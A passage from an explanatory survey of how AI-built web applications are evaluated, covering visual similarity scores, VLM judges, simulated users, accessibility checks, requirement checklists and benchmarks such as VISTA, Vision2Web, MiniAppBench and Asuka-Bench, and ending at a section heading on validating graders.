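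| Does it match the design? | Similarity to a reference image | Yes, almost exactly |
| Does it look good? | A VLM judge that uses a rubric or compares two pages | Probably, many people would call it elegant |
| Can a person use it? | A simulated user, accessibility checks | Badly, many guests can't see which dates are free |

A page with large black text and plain buttons could get low marks for its looks and still give guests no trouble.

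### Similarity to a reference image

Pixel measures such as frame entropy can only detect that something is on the screen. If the evaluator has a picture of the intended design, a script can compare it with a screenshot of the agent's page, pixel by pixel, and average the differences in colour. This works when the images are nearly identical. But if the agent makes the guesthouse's banner 20 pixels taller, everything below it moves, and the script reports large differences that a guest would hardly notice. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) notes that such comparisons often differ from human judgement.

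Many benchmarks use CLIP instead. CLIP is a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match pictures with their captions. It converts an image into a long list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists. A CLIP score treats the two lists, a and b, as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The taller banner hardly changes the score, because CLIP compares the general content of the images. For the same reason, CLIP misses details. The standard versions shrink an image to 224 or 336 pixels on each side, which makes small text unreadable. A copy of the booking page with the wrong price, or without the "Book" button, could still score very high. CLIP also can't detect whether a button works, because it compares only images.

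*VISTA* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines CLIP with two other measures. The May 2026 version of the benchmark covers ten kinds of web application, such as a job board and a music streaming service, with 128 pages designed in Figma. People marked 3,253 buttons, links and other controls on these designs and recorded what each should do.

The evaluator opens the finished application in a browser and finds the page that corresponds to each design. It shifts and stretches the design's coordinates to fit the page, then looks for each control near its expected position. A control gets a localization score of 1 if its area overlaps enough with the expected area. Otherwise, it gets 0.3 if its centre is within 150 pixels of the expected position, or 0.15 if it is within 600 pixels. The evaluator then tries the control and scores its behaviour from 0 to 1. For example, a link should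 change the page's address, and a text field should accept text.

The combined score is the average product of the two scores, S = (1/N) Σ LᵢBᵢ. A button in exactly the right place that does nothing gets 0. A small button that works perfectly but is 200 pixels from its expected position gets only 0.15, even if visitors would find it just as easily there.

| Model | CLIP | Localization | Behaviour | Combined |
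|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.853 | 0.602 | 0.283 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.818 | 0.543 | 0.330 | 0.251 |
| Claude Opus | 0.764 | 0.595 | 0.336 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.715 | 0.505 | 0.313 | 0.233 |

GPT-5.5 copied the designs best, but its controls worked least well. Guo and colleagues conclude that visual fidelity and functional correctness are "partially decoupled". The ranking alone is weak evidence for this, because it covers only four systems, whose behaviour scores are close together.

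Comparing the inputs gives more convincing evidence that knowing more about the design helped the agents copy it but did little to make the result work. When the agents could choose their own technologies, some runs provided a text description and screenshots of the design, and others added Figma's layout data. The extra data raised the average CLIP score from 0.728 to 0.827 and localization from 0.507 to 0.600. But behaviour rose only from 0.322 to 0.329, and the combined score fell slightly, from 0.264 to 0.261.

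The localization score also has a weakness, because agents that received only the text description and never saw the design still averaged 0.489, almost as much as the agents with screenshots. Part of the score probably comes from conventions that most websites share, such as a menu along the top, and from partial credit for controls that are far from their expected positions.

### A judge that compares page and design

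*Vision2Web* uses a VLM judge to compare the result with the design and a browser agent to test the functions. It has 193 tasks based on real websites, with 918 prototype images (pictures of the pages that the coding agent has to build) and 1,255 test cases. In 100 tasks, the coding agent reproduces a single static page for desktop, tablet and phone screens. In another 66, it builds several linked pages. In the other 27, it builds a full website with a database and is also given a written list of requirements.

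The VLM judge compares each finished page with its prototype one block at a time, such as the header or a row of products. It scores each block against a rubric, and the page's visual score is the average. A missing row of products lowers this score directly but might hardly change a CLIP comparison of the whole page. The browser agent follows workflows whose checks each specify an objective, a set of actions and a criterion for passing. The specified actions keep the agent from wandering through the site or reaching the goal by an unintended route.

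Here, too, models with similar functional scores could differ greatly in appearance. On the tasks with several linked pages, in the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.7 for function and 46.5 for appearance, while GPT-5 scored 61.4 and 23.9. How well a model copied one page was also a poor guide to how well it built a whole website. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average on static pages, 55.8, but on full websites it scored only 11.7 for appearance and 22.6 for function.

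In the evaluation of static pages, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 63.3 on desktop screens to 55.8 on tablets and 48.3 on phones. An evaluator that takes only desktop screenshots would miss this drop, which matters because many of the guesthouse's visitors would probably book on their phones.

He and colleagues had people assess the same pages as the judge for 100 prototypes. The average rank correlation was 0.66 between the judge and the people, and 0.78 between one person and another. The judge's median correlation was higher than its average, at 0.80, so it seems to have ranked most pages about as well as a person and a minority much worse. The browser agent gave the correct verdict on 218 of 250 checks (87.2%).

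Gemini 3 Pro was both the judge and the winner on static pages, so it may have favoured its own work. To test how much the choice of judge matters, He and colleagues had four models score 567 pages from newer systems. Some judges gave higher scores than others, but all four ranked the systems in the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro last even though it was one of the judges. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the newer ranking, but the check didn't repeat the original comparison on static pages.

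A reference design makes grading easier because the judge doesn't need taste. In *CANVAS* (2025), a benchmark in which models reproduce designs with the tools of a design program, human design experts saw the original and two attempts at it, and chose the better attempt or declared a tie. Their overall preferences between models matched the benchmark's automatic scores. But the guesthouse owner, like most people who ask for a website in a sentence or two, has no design to compare with.

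### Whether a page looks good

Without a design, a VLM judge can score a screenshot against a rubric with criteria such as consistent spacing, clear headings and colours that go together. Judges may use the scale differently, as the four in *Vision2Web* did, so a 70 from one may mean the same as a 60 from another. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two pages made for the same request and picks the better one. This avoids the problem of scale, but a page's win rate then depends on its opponents, and a poor page can beat a worse one.

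People who compare the same screens often disagree about which is better. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), pairs of participants preferred the same screen 62.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of only about 0.25. Participants agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as logins and media players (54% to 57%).

This limits how often any judge can agree with individual users. If a share p of people prefer the more popular screen in a pair, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.624 when p is about 0.75. A perfect judge, which always picks the more popular screen, would then match a randomly chosen person about 75% of the time, and less if some pairs divide people more than others. A VLM judge that agrees with individual users 70% of the time on such screens may therefore be close to the limit.

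Professional designers have individual preferences too. For *DesignPref* (2025), models produced four versions of a screen for each of 100 descriptions, giving six possible pairs per description and 600 in total. Twenty designers marked which screen in a pair they preferred and how strongly. Data like these make it possible to predict what a particular designer will like, which may be more useful than predicting an average taste that few people share. The guesthouse owner presumably cares more about the guests' taste than the average internet user's.

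A screenshot also leaves out much of what people respond to. *PerceptUI* (2026) tested judges on human preferences between generated websites. All the judges that used only screenshots agreed poorly with people, probably in part because some preferences depended on how the sites behaved or how well they did the requested job.

### A simulated first-time visitor

An evaluator can test whether a site is easy to use by having a browser agent try it without instructions. *FRONTALK*, a benchmark by Wu, Xue and colleagues (January 2026), uses this method. It has 100 ten-turn conversations in which a simulated customer asks a model to build a website and then requests changes. In total, 3,676 test cases cover all the requests.

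The benchmark uses a browser agent in two roles. As an informed tester, the agent receives a test case, its pass and fail conditions, and the instructions for building the site. It must search the site thoroughly before deciding that a feature is missing. As a naive user, the agent receives only a general description of the site's purpose. It explores the site, comes up with tasks a visitor might want to do, tries them, and summarizes the experience.

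In one example, the naive user visits a news site, plays a sports video, closes a storm warning, looks up the weather in New York and subscribes to news alerts with an invented email address. A second model then compares the record of this visit with the record of a visit to a reference site built for the same request, and decides which site was easier to learn and use. A coding model's usability score is its win rate against the reference sites, where 50% means a tie.

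The two roles can give different results. After ten turns of written requests, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-Coder 480B passed nearly the same share of test cases, 61.6% and 62.5%, but their usability scores were 71.5% and 62.3%. Wu and colleagues found that weaker models lost usability points mostly because features were broken. For stronger models, design details mattered more, such as an easy-to-reach menu or a message confirming that a form had been sent. Customers rarely ask for these details, so a test based on the request may not cover them.

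When people repeated the grading, they agreed with the automated usability verdict 69.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.563. Agreement on whether a test case passed was higher, at about 80% with a kappa of 0.59. The kappas are close partly because Wu and colleagues used a more lenient, weighted kappa for usability, where a verdict can be a win, a loss or a tie. It counts confusing a win with a tie as a much smaller error than confusing a win with a loss.

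The usability figure also covers only half of the method. The three participants compared 150 pairs of records of the agent's visits. This tests whether the second model judges the records as a person would, but not whether real first-time visitors would have had the same experience as the agent.

They may not, because at each step the naive user sees a screenshot with a number on every element it can operate, and a list of the elements' text. It therefore can't overlook a link that doesn't look like one, and it can read a pale grey label from the list. On the guesthouse site, it might easily choose a free date even if many guests couldn't find one. Like other evaluators that make up their own tasks, it may also fail to notice that the site lacks a feature.

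The choice of judge also affects the size of the differences between models. Three judges ranked four models' sites in the same order for usability, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.0% and GPT-4o 55.0% when GPT-4o was the judge, compared with 61.3% and 61.0% when Qwen2.5-VL-72B was.

### Interfaces that agents find easy

If browser agents can stand in for users, they could help improve a design as well as grade it. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this in *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface*. A coding model creates an application, and an agent that controls the screen tries to complete tasks in it. The coding model receives a summary of the agent's attempts and revises the application to make the tasks easier.

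The benchmark has 52 applications with 30 tasks each. GPT-5 proposed the tasks, and people removed those that were trivial or made no sense. For each finished application, GPT-5 reads the code, decides whether the application supports each task, and writes a script to check whether the agent has completed it. Lin and colleagues measure success by these checks and do not count appearance.

The agent's feedback led to plainer styling, higher contrast and simpler layouts. In an application for controlling festival lights, the coding model added "increase" and "reduce" buttons next to the sliders, because the agent could click a button more reliably than drag a slider.

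Some of these changes would also help people. Higher contrast makes text easier to read, and buttons help anyone who can't drag a slider precisely. But Lin and colleagues were designing interfaces for agents, and they describe many stylistic details that matter to people as redundant for an agent. In some of their own requests, designing for agents conflicts with giving the customer what they asked for. One was for a farm's website with a hand-drawn watercolour look, and the festival application was supposed to be "vibrant and dynamic". Removing decoration from either could help the agent but fail to meet the request. Another was for a game in which the word "RED" might appear in blue letters and the player has to click the colour of the letters. That game is meant to be confusing, so a version that is easier to play isn't necessarily better.

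An agent's failure on a task is also weak evidence that people would fail. GPT-5's original applications supported 67.9% of the tasks, but the agent completed only 24.5%, or about 36% of the supported ones. Many of the failures on supported tasks probably came from the agent's own limits, since it was a small model that had to click by screen coordinates and could take at most 20 steps.

The revisions didn't clearly solve this problem. After feedback on both missing features and navigation, GPT-5's applications supported 81.5% of the tasks, and the agent completed 26.0% of all tasks, or about 32% of the supported ones. That success rate was slightly lower than before, perhaps because the newly supported tasks were harder. On applications by the weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B, the agent's success rate on supported tasks rose from 17% to 32%. The method seems useful for finding missing features and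 very awkward controls, but a developer would have to ask people whether they prefer the revised designs.

### Accessibility checks

Some parts of usability have written standards. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) contain 86 criteria for making websites usable by people with disabilities, and scripts can check some of them precisely. Contrast is the clearest example. If L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the contrast ratio is

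(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

Text of normal size needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5. A typical pale grey has a luminance of about 0.5, so its ratio on a white background is 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9. A script could calculate this and would immediately find the fault in the guesthouse's calendar, whereas a comparison with the designer's picture would have rewarded the fault.

Most criteria are harder to check. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Fischer and colleagues in which the widely used automatic checkers together covered only about a sixth of the criteria. Such checkers mostly inspect a page's code without using the page. They can find an image that lacks a description, but they generally can't tell whether an existing description is right, or whether someone who uses only a keyboard can get out of a pop-up window.

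*InterA11y* gives a language model tools to investigate accessibility problems. The model can press keys, track which element is active, run a virtual screen reader (a program that turns the page into speech or text for blind users) and view the page in shades of grey. A rubric lists the evidence required for each criterion. Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 197 elements from 54 real web pages, using ten criteria that often require interaction to check. The system found 79.0% of the errors that human reviewers had identified, and 93.1% of its reports were correct.

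Ordinary browser agents did much worse with the same rubrics. The better of the two, Browser Use, found 36.0% of the errors, and about a quarter of its reports were wrong. An agent can evidently operate a page without being good at noticing what would stop someone else from using it. The other agent, AgentLab, found 22.2% of the errors without *InterA11y*'s tools and 44.9% with them. Even the full system found only about half of the problems with keyboard use and with feedback such as error messages, so a site may be inaccessible even if the system reports no errors.

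Coding agents produce many of the errors that simpler checkers can find. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had agents build 90 websites: course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. A script went through each site's functions, stopping at intervals for three accessibility checkers to inspect the page, so they could find errors that appear only after a visitor opens a form or chart.

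Of the 90 websites, 80 passed every functional test, but all 90 had text with too little contrast, and 58 had controls whose name or role a screen reader couldn't determine properly. The average site had about 80 elements with accessibility errors. Agents mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, but no agent ran an accessibility check.

Three blind testers also tried to complete tasks on some of the sites. The table compares the number of problems each tester reported with the number of elements the checkers flagged.

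| Website | Problems reported by each tester | Elements flagged by the checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 4, 2, 3 | 6 |
| Meal planner | 10, 7, 5 | 15 |
| Travel journal | 2, 2, 3 | 25 |

The travel journal had the most flagged elements, but the testers found about as few problems there as in the course catalogue. One likely reason is that contrast errors, the most common kind, don't affect someone who listens to the page. The same errors could be the main obstacle for someone with weak eyesight. An evaluator therefore can't learn much from an error count about how hard a site is to use without also considering who is using it and which tasks the errors affect.

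These studies with people cover different parts of usability. The designers and other participants compared how screens looked, and the blind testers reported what got in their way during real tasks. Neither group's responses can show how quickly a sighted guest would learn to use the booking site, or whether they would understand its cancellation rules. Accessibility checkers don't measure these things either, since a site can meet every criterion and still have a confusing menu.

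Improving accessibility can also make other qualities worse. Huq and colleagues repeated 24 of the runs with a "Skill", a file of instructions that the agent can load when it needs them. A general accessibility-checking Skill raised the average accessibility score from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the functional score fell by 19 points. Another Skill, which included scripts for measuring contrast, cut the share of elements with contrast errors from 12.5% to 4.0%. Neither Skill produced a site without accessibility errors. The guesthouse owner should check that the booking form still works after asking an agent to fix the pale grey calendar.

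## Judging whether the software is what was asked for

A booking site can run, look good and be easy to use without being the site the owner had in mind. To judge intent alignment, an evaluator has to work out what the request requires, usually as a written list, and then check the finished software against those requirements. A mistake in the list can distort the score as much as a mistake in the checking.

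### From a request to a list of requirements

Suppose the guesthouse has one room and the owner's request is the earlier one: "Make me a booking site. Guests should see straight away which dates are free." The evaluator first splits this request into requirements that can pass or fail separately, such as "a guest can book free dates".

The evaluator also has to decide what the owner expects but didn't write. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, counts a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote a clause in the request that states it, and as implicit otherwise. For example, an owner who asks for a hotel booking site probably won't say that it must not double-book a room, because owners rarely mention what they take for granted.

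Some implicit requirements are less certain. In an example from *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a Pomodoro timer (a timer for work sessions) that plays a sound when it finishes. The checklist requires the sound, but also that the user can set, start, pause and reset the timer. Most people would probably be annoyed by a timer they couldn't pause, so requiring these controls seems reasonable, but the user never asked for them.

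A competent engineer can also foresee roughly what a customer will want without knowing the details. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes an audit of 147 groups of requirements that agents receive partway through a task. The auditor records separately whether the earlier information suggested the general direction of the new requirements and whether it supported the exact behaviour tested. An agent could foresee that guests will want to cancel bookings, but not that the owner wants 48 hours' notice, so a fair list might include cancellation but not the deadline.

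Each requirement then needs a criterion that a tester can observe, and usually a weight. The weighted pass rate is

score = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of requirement i, and pᵢ is 1 if the software meets it and 0 if it doesn't. OpenGame-Bench's Intent Alignment score is of this kind. For the guesthouse, the list might be:

| Requirement | Source | Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest can book free dates | Explicit | 5 | A booking for 3 to 5 May brings up a confirmation and is still there after a reload |
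| Guests see straight away which dates are free | Explicit | 4 | The front page shows the free dates |
| Two guests can't book the same night | Implicit | 4 | The site refuses a second booking for 3 May |
| The form rejects impossible dates | Implicit | 2 | The site refuses a departure before the arrival |

Two careful readers could disagree about the second criterion. One might insist that "straight away" means on the front page, while the other might accept a clear calendar that opens when the guest presses "Check dates". Suppose the agent's site has such a calendar, takes bookings and rejects impossible dates, but allows double bookings. The first reader would give it 7 of 15 points (47%) and the second 11 (73%).

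The weights also depend on judgement. When Liu and colleagues surveyed people about 24 quality measures, functional fit to the request received 17.3% of the total weight based on product managers' rankings and 11.5% based on data scientists' rankings.

### Errors before the software runs

The 27-point difference between the two readers has nothing to do with how the site behaves. Other changes to the list can have a similar effect. The table keeps the second reader's view of "straight away":

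| List | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The original four requirements | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| The evaluator forgets double bookings | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| The evaluator adds a confirmation email, with a weight of 3, which the owner never requested | 11 of 18 | 61% |

A requirement missing from the evaluation is hard to notice because nothing fails, as with a lax test. An added requirement lowers the scores of agents that followed the request closely and rewards those that happen to include the extra feature.

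If the same model writes the code and the list of criteria, it can misread the request the same way in both. For example, a guest who books 3 to 5 May stays two nights and leaves on the 5th, so another guest can arrive that day. If the model thinks the room is taken on all three dates, its criterion might be that the calendar marks 3, 4 and 5 May as unavailable. The faulty site would then pass and a correct one would fail, even if the browser agent carried out the test perfectly.

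The number of requirements to check also matters. Liu and colleagues found that models scored higher on average on vague requests than on clear ones. After inspecting the results, they concluded that a vague request leaves the model more freedom and gives the judge fewer details to mark as wrong. A high score on a vague request may therefore mean only that there was little to check. Only 78 of their 1,572 requests were vague, and the overall score also covers things like code quality, but the explanation is plausible.

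### How benchmarks audit their lists

Liu and colleagues had three models from different companies draft each checklist, and people merged and validated the drafts. Using several models makes one model's misreading less likely to reach the final checklist, although they may all make the same mistake. A careful checklist can't make up for a weak check, and in WebCoderBench the judge compares the checklist with the application's code without using the application.

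*RefCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which users supply screenshots along with their requests, uses a model to review each checklist in two stages. The model first looks for missing items but may not invent any. It then checks whether the user's instructions clearly support each item and looks for items that reward the opposite of what the user wants. For example, if the user wants something different from the screenshot, an item that rewards copying it would penalize the correct result.

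Auditors can also compare the requirements with the tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to do this. The model reads the instructions, the tests and, where available, the agents' attempts, and is told to report faults in the benchmark but not the agents' mistakes.

Even if few checklist items are faulty, many checklists can contain at least one faulty item. For *OctoBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow instructions from several sources, two people reviewed a sample of checklist items and found more than 95% valid. Some of the faulty items relied on constraints that nobody had stated. If 95% of items were valid and the errors were independent, only about 44% of 16-item lists would have no faulty item (0.95¹⁶). An error rate this small has little effect on an average over many items, but a large effect on a measure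 that requires a project to pass every item.

### MiniAppBench: a separate score for intention

A single pass rate can't distinguish an application that doesn't match the request from one that matches it but works badly. *MiniAppBench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates separately whether an application fits the request and how well it works. The benchmark has 500 requests for small interactive web pages, such as games and science simulations. 77 come directly from users, and a model wrote the other 423 as variations on real requests.

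A model also writes an evaluation reference for each request, following guidelines from human experts. The reference can include requirements the user did not state. For example, the reference for a "choice simulator for one week" specified a seven-day cycle, and the judge noticed that the finished simulation stopped after five days.

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reads the page's code, operates the page in a browser and gives three scores from 0 to 1:

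- **Intention** is whether the page achieves the user's main goal. A pendulum simulation, for instance, should swing periodically and conserve energy.
- **Static** covers the page's parts and the organisation of its code, such as whether a weather dashboard has labelled fields for temperature and humidity.
- **Dynamic** covers what happens during use, including a series of actions or an unusual input such as a task with no name.

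A page passes only if its lowest score is at least 0.8. In one example, a page that used a falling apple to demonstrate gravity got 0.9 for Intention, 0.9 for Static and 0.3 for Dynamic, so it failed. The apple's motion broke the laws of physics, and the apple disappeared after repeated clicks.

The boundary between Intention and Dynamic isn't always clear. Correct physics counts towards Intention for the pendulum, but the apple's incorrect motion lowered only its Dynamic score. The pass rate combines the three scores, so it doesn't measure how often a model misunderstood the user. In 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest pass rate of the 16 models, at 45.5%, and the average was 17.1%.

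The judge relies heavily on the references. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, its accuracy on 200 tasks that experts had also labelled fell from 89.6% to 60.1%. Errors in the references could therefore make the judge much less accurate, but Zhang and colleagues don't correct them by hand. Experts audited the references and found them useful, and leaving them unedited makes the method easier to repeat and extend.

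The pass rate at the 0.8 threshold also depends heavily on the judge. For these 200 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 46.0% of GPT-5.2's pages, GPT-5.2 itself passed 11.0%, and Qwen3-Coder 480B passed 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues chose Gemini because it agreed best with the experts. *WebViSE* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 to judge the MiniAppBench tasks, notes that they calibrated the threshold for Gemini.

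Knowing the request can make a judge too generous, just as someone who knows that a drawing is supposed to be a cat will see a cat more easily. For 55 graphical requests, Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess each page before seeing the request, then compare the two. Across the 165 pages made by three models, false passes fell from 25 to 4, but false fails rose from 8 to 22. Total errors fell only from 33 to 26, so the method is most useful when a false pass is the worse mistake.

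Zhang and colleagues removed vague requests and rewrote the rest to be explicit, because they wanted to test how well models build applications, not how well models resolve ambiguity. A high Intention score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle the guesthouse owner's two sentences.

### Asuka-Bench: vague requests and rounds of feedback

*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) centers its test on vague requests. For each of 50 web projects, a model writes a detailed requirements document and then a short request that omits most of the details. The coding agent sees only the request and any sample data it needs. For example, it might be asked for a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts, while the hidden document also prohibits adding an out-of-stock product to the cart.

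The requests are vague, but the instructions for writing them require every function in the document to appear in some form. The agent therefore mostly has to guess how a feature should behave, and less often whether the customer wants it.

The benchmark, published in June 2026, has 784 weighted tasks with 2,402 expected outcomes. After the agent builds a project, a browser agent tests it, and another model, playing the user, turns the failures into written feedback. The coding agent then revises its work, for three rounds in total. Wang and colleagues report three metrics:

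- The project completion rate is the share of projects that pass every task.
- The weighted task pass rate uses the formula above, with each task passing or failing as a whole.
- The weighted criteria pass rate gives partial credit. A task with two of its three expected outcomes earns two thirds of its weight.

One project is a page that ranks suppliers. Its 16 tasks have a total weight of 57. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 6 tasks in the first round, 11 by the second and 14 by the third. The two remaining tasks, comparing several suppliers on one chart and handling a chart that can't be drawn, have weights of 4 and 3. The weighted task pass rate is therefore 50/57, or 88%, but the project still counts as incomplete.

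The weights reflect how hard a task is to implement, not how much the user cares about it. A simple feature, such as seeing which dates are free, could get a low weight even though it is the only one the guesthouse owner described.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models in two agent frameworks, OpenHands and Claude Code, in 13 combinations. The table shows five of them, in percent:

| Model and framework | Tasks, round 1 | Tasks, round 2 | Tasks, round 3 | Criteria, round 3 | Complete projects |
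|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenHands | 56.6 | 82.1 | 90.1 | 95.1 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 55.7 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 93.6 | 46 |
| Kimi-K2.6, OpenHands | 44.3 | 74.7 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 50 |
| GLM-5, OpenHands | 40.5 | 64.4 | 75.3 | 83.3 | 32 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro, Claude Code | 24.7 | 39.8 | 51.8 | 60.9 | 8 |

Most of the improvement came in the second round. Kimi-K2.6 started more than 11 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ended less than 3 behind, so a single-round test would have made it look much worse than it is for a customer who gives feedback. GPT-5.4 competed but also served as the browser agent and the simulated user, which might have helped it. Its lead over Kimi-K2.6 is within the margin of error anyway.

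All 13 combinations scored highest on checks that something exists on the page, lower on checks that it works, and lowest on checks of unusual situations such as invalid input. After three rounds, scores for unusual situations ranged from 42.2% to 87.6%.

Wang and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps separate misunderstanding a request from failing to carry it out. They gave models the full requirements document and one round to build. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.1%, compared with 55.7% from the short request. The missing details therefore account for about 12 of the points it lost with the short request. It still fell 32 points short with the full document, so its larger problem in the first round was building what the document described.

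All six models in this comparison scored 8.7 to 26.6 points higher with the short request and three rounds than with the full document. With the full document, the models had no feedback and no chance to repair their work, so this doesn't mean that customers should write vague requests.

The simulated user is also unusually helpful. If a feature fails badly, the browser agent skips the tasks that depend on it and reports only on the tasks it tried, which directs the coding agent to the underlying fault. In the second round, GLM-5 repaired 61.8% of the failures reported this way, compared with 45.9% when the browser agent tested everything. The guesthouse owner probably wouldn't test every function after each revision or describe the failures so systematically.

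When Wang and colleagues allowed Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight rounds, it eventually passed every task, which they take as evidence that all the tasks are achievable. The result doesn't show that an engineer could have inferred the requirements from the request, because the agent had received a lot of feedback about them by then. The feedback and the final score also come from the same tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tests.

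### FlowCheck: letting the user state what should happen

The person who made the request knows best what it meant but may not be able to write a test. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who create applications with a coding agent and don't read the code.

They first studied what goes wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial service Lovable each built four applications: a speaker schedule, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each application went through four steps, from the first version to later additions and changes. Vir and colleagues wrote down what they expected before generating anything, so the finished applications couldn't influence their expectations. They found 23 distinct failures of five kinds:

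| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The display doesn't match the data or action behind it | Clicking a small picture opens a different one |
| A later change removes an earlier rule | A speaker can suddenly hold several slots |
| The page offers an action that doesn't work | Dropping a card on the archive area does nothing |
| A change breaks a working feature | Cards no longer show their status after a redesign |
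| The application doesn't save its data properly | After a reload, the saved favourites are different pictures |

The applications still appeared to work in these cases, so a check for crashes would have missed the failures. The evaluator also has to keep track of earlier requests, because the latest one may not repeat a rule such as one slot per speaker.

With FlowCheck, a user opens the application and completes a sentence of the form "When I take this action, these things update" by clicking on the page. The guesthouse owner could choose the "Book" button as the action and the calendar as the thing that should change. The tool turns this into a constraint:

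P(write to calendar | click "Book") = 1

The 1 means that every path through the code after the click must update the calendar, while a 0 would mean that no path may update it. Constraints can also require that a value come from a particular field or that the data persist after a reload. FlowCheck then uses CodeQL, a program that traces how data moves through code, to look for violations.

FlowCheck never runs the application, so it complements execution-grounded evaluation but can't replace it. It produces the same result every time and can examine paths that a browser agent might never try. But it checks where a value comes from, not whether the calculation is right, so a total that adds the price to the number of nights instead of multiplying them could pass. The tool also can't fully check applications built with common frameworks such as React, and its constraints could fully express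 only 11 of the 23 failures.

Vir and colleagues plan a user study to test whether people without programming experience can use FlowCheck and understand its findings, but they have no results yet. So far they have tested whether it detects violations once somebody has written the constraints. They inserted 30 violations into four applications, and FlowCheck found all 30 without a false alarm. The best combination of model and prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most detailed prompt, found 26.

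The comparison gives FlowCheck an advantage, because each inserted fault broke a constraint the tool already had, while the models received at most a list of features and general advice on what to check. The perfect score shows that the tool applies its constraints correctly, but not how many faults the guesthouse owner would find, since the owner would first have to think of the right constraints.

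### Guessing, asking and following a bad instruction

Even with a good list, an evaluator has to decide how to treat an agent that lacked information. If nobody can answer questions, the agent has to guess, and penalizing it for choosing one of several reasonable designs seems unfair. If a customer is available, guessing is harder to defend, because the customer may not discover a wrong guess until it has caused trouble.

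An agent should ask the owner a question when p × h > q, where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, h is the harm a wrong guess would do and q is the inconvenience of the question. Suppose we measure harm and inconvenience in the owner's time, and a question takes two minutes. A guess about the colour of a button might have a 50% chance of being wrong but take a minute to fix, so the agent should guess. A wrong guess about refunds might lead to an hour of arguments with guests. With the same 50% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so the agent should ask.

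*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether agents can clarify a client's request. The agent starts with an incomplete request, and a simulated client knows the rest. The benchmark then uses two evaluations based on the same hidden requirements. One consists of prepared questions about them, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. The other runs acceptance tests on the finished software, which in this example would check how it handles approved and unapproved cancellations. Comparing the results could help distinguish a lucky guess from a sound understanding.

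One good reason not to reward an agent for every question it asks, though, is that the client may have turned to an agent to avoid making dozens of small decisions. In *Take It From Here* (2026), which tests agents that take over existing projects, the agent is supposed to go ahead when it has enough information. The test also scores the agent's account of the requirements directly, deducting points for missing or extra ones. In *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), the agent can ask a simulated user for missing details but shouldn't ask for the complete solution.

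Good questions don't guarantee good software either. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden constraints than Claude Opus 4.8, but its overall score was one point lower. The earlier experiment with unused table libraries is more extreme, because those agents had clear instructions and still delivered the wrong thing. Questions should probably count in a test of communication, but they are of little use to a customer who wants a working site and gets a bad one.

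Bad instructions are harder to handle. Suppose the owner asks for free dates in pale grey on white. One view is that the agent should comply because it is the owner's site, and that an evaluator who deducts points is imposing personal taste. The people who checked Asuka-Bench's verdicts similarly applied only the literal text of each criterion, not their own standards.

The other view is that people give instructions for a reason, and an agent that ignores the reason hasn't really helped. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone who turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. Silencing every call follows the instruction, but the person may still want emergency contacts to get through. Likewise, the guesthouse owner wanted guests to see the free dates straight away, and pale grey makes that harder.

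An agent can respect both views by following the instruction and pointing out the problem. One of the simulated users in InteractWeb-Bench gives contradictory instructions, defends them briefly when the agent notices, and then supplies the correct ones. Real customers may be more stubborn, and sometimes they will be right. An evaluator who wants to credit a warning has to read the agent's messages as well as test the site, because the finished page looks the same with or without the warning.

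The case for building exactly what the owner asked for is weakest when doing so would harm other people. If the owner asked for a public calendar with every guest's name and phone number, the guests would lose their privacy without their consent. An evaluator could reasonably mark down an agent that built this without objecting, even though it followed the request exactly.

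## How closely automated graders agree with people

In execution-grounded evaluation, models make many of the judgments, such as whether a booking went through or whether a site meets the owner's request. To check a model's reliability, an evaluator can have people judge some of the same software and count how often their judgments match the model's. The strength of this evidence depends on what people judged, how independently they worked and how the evaluator measured agreement.

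### How to validate a grader

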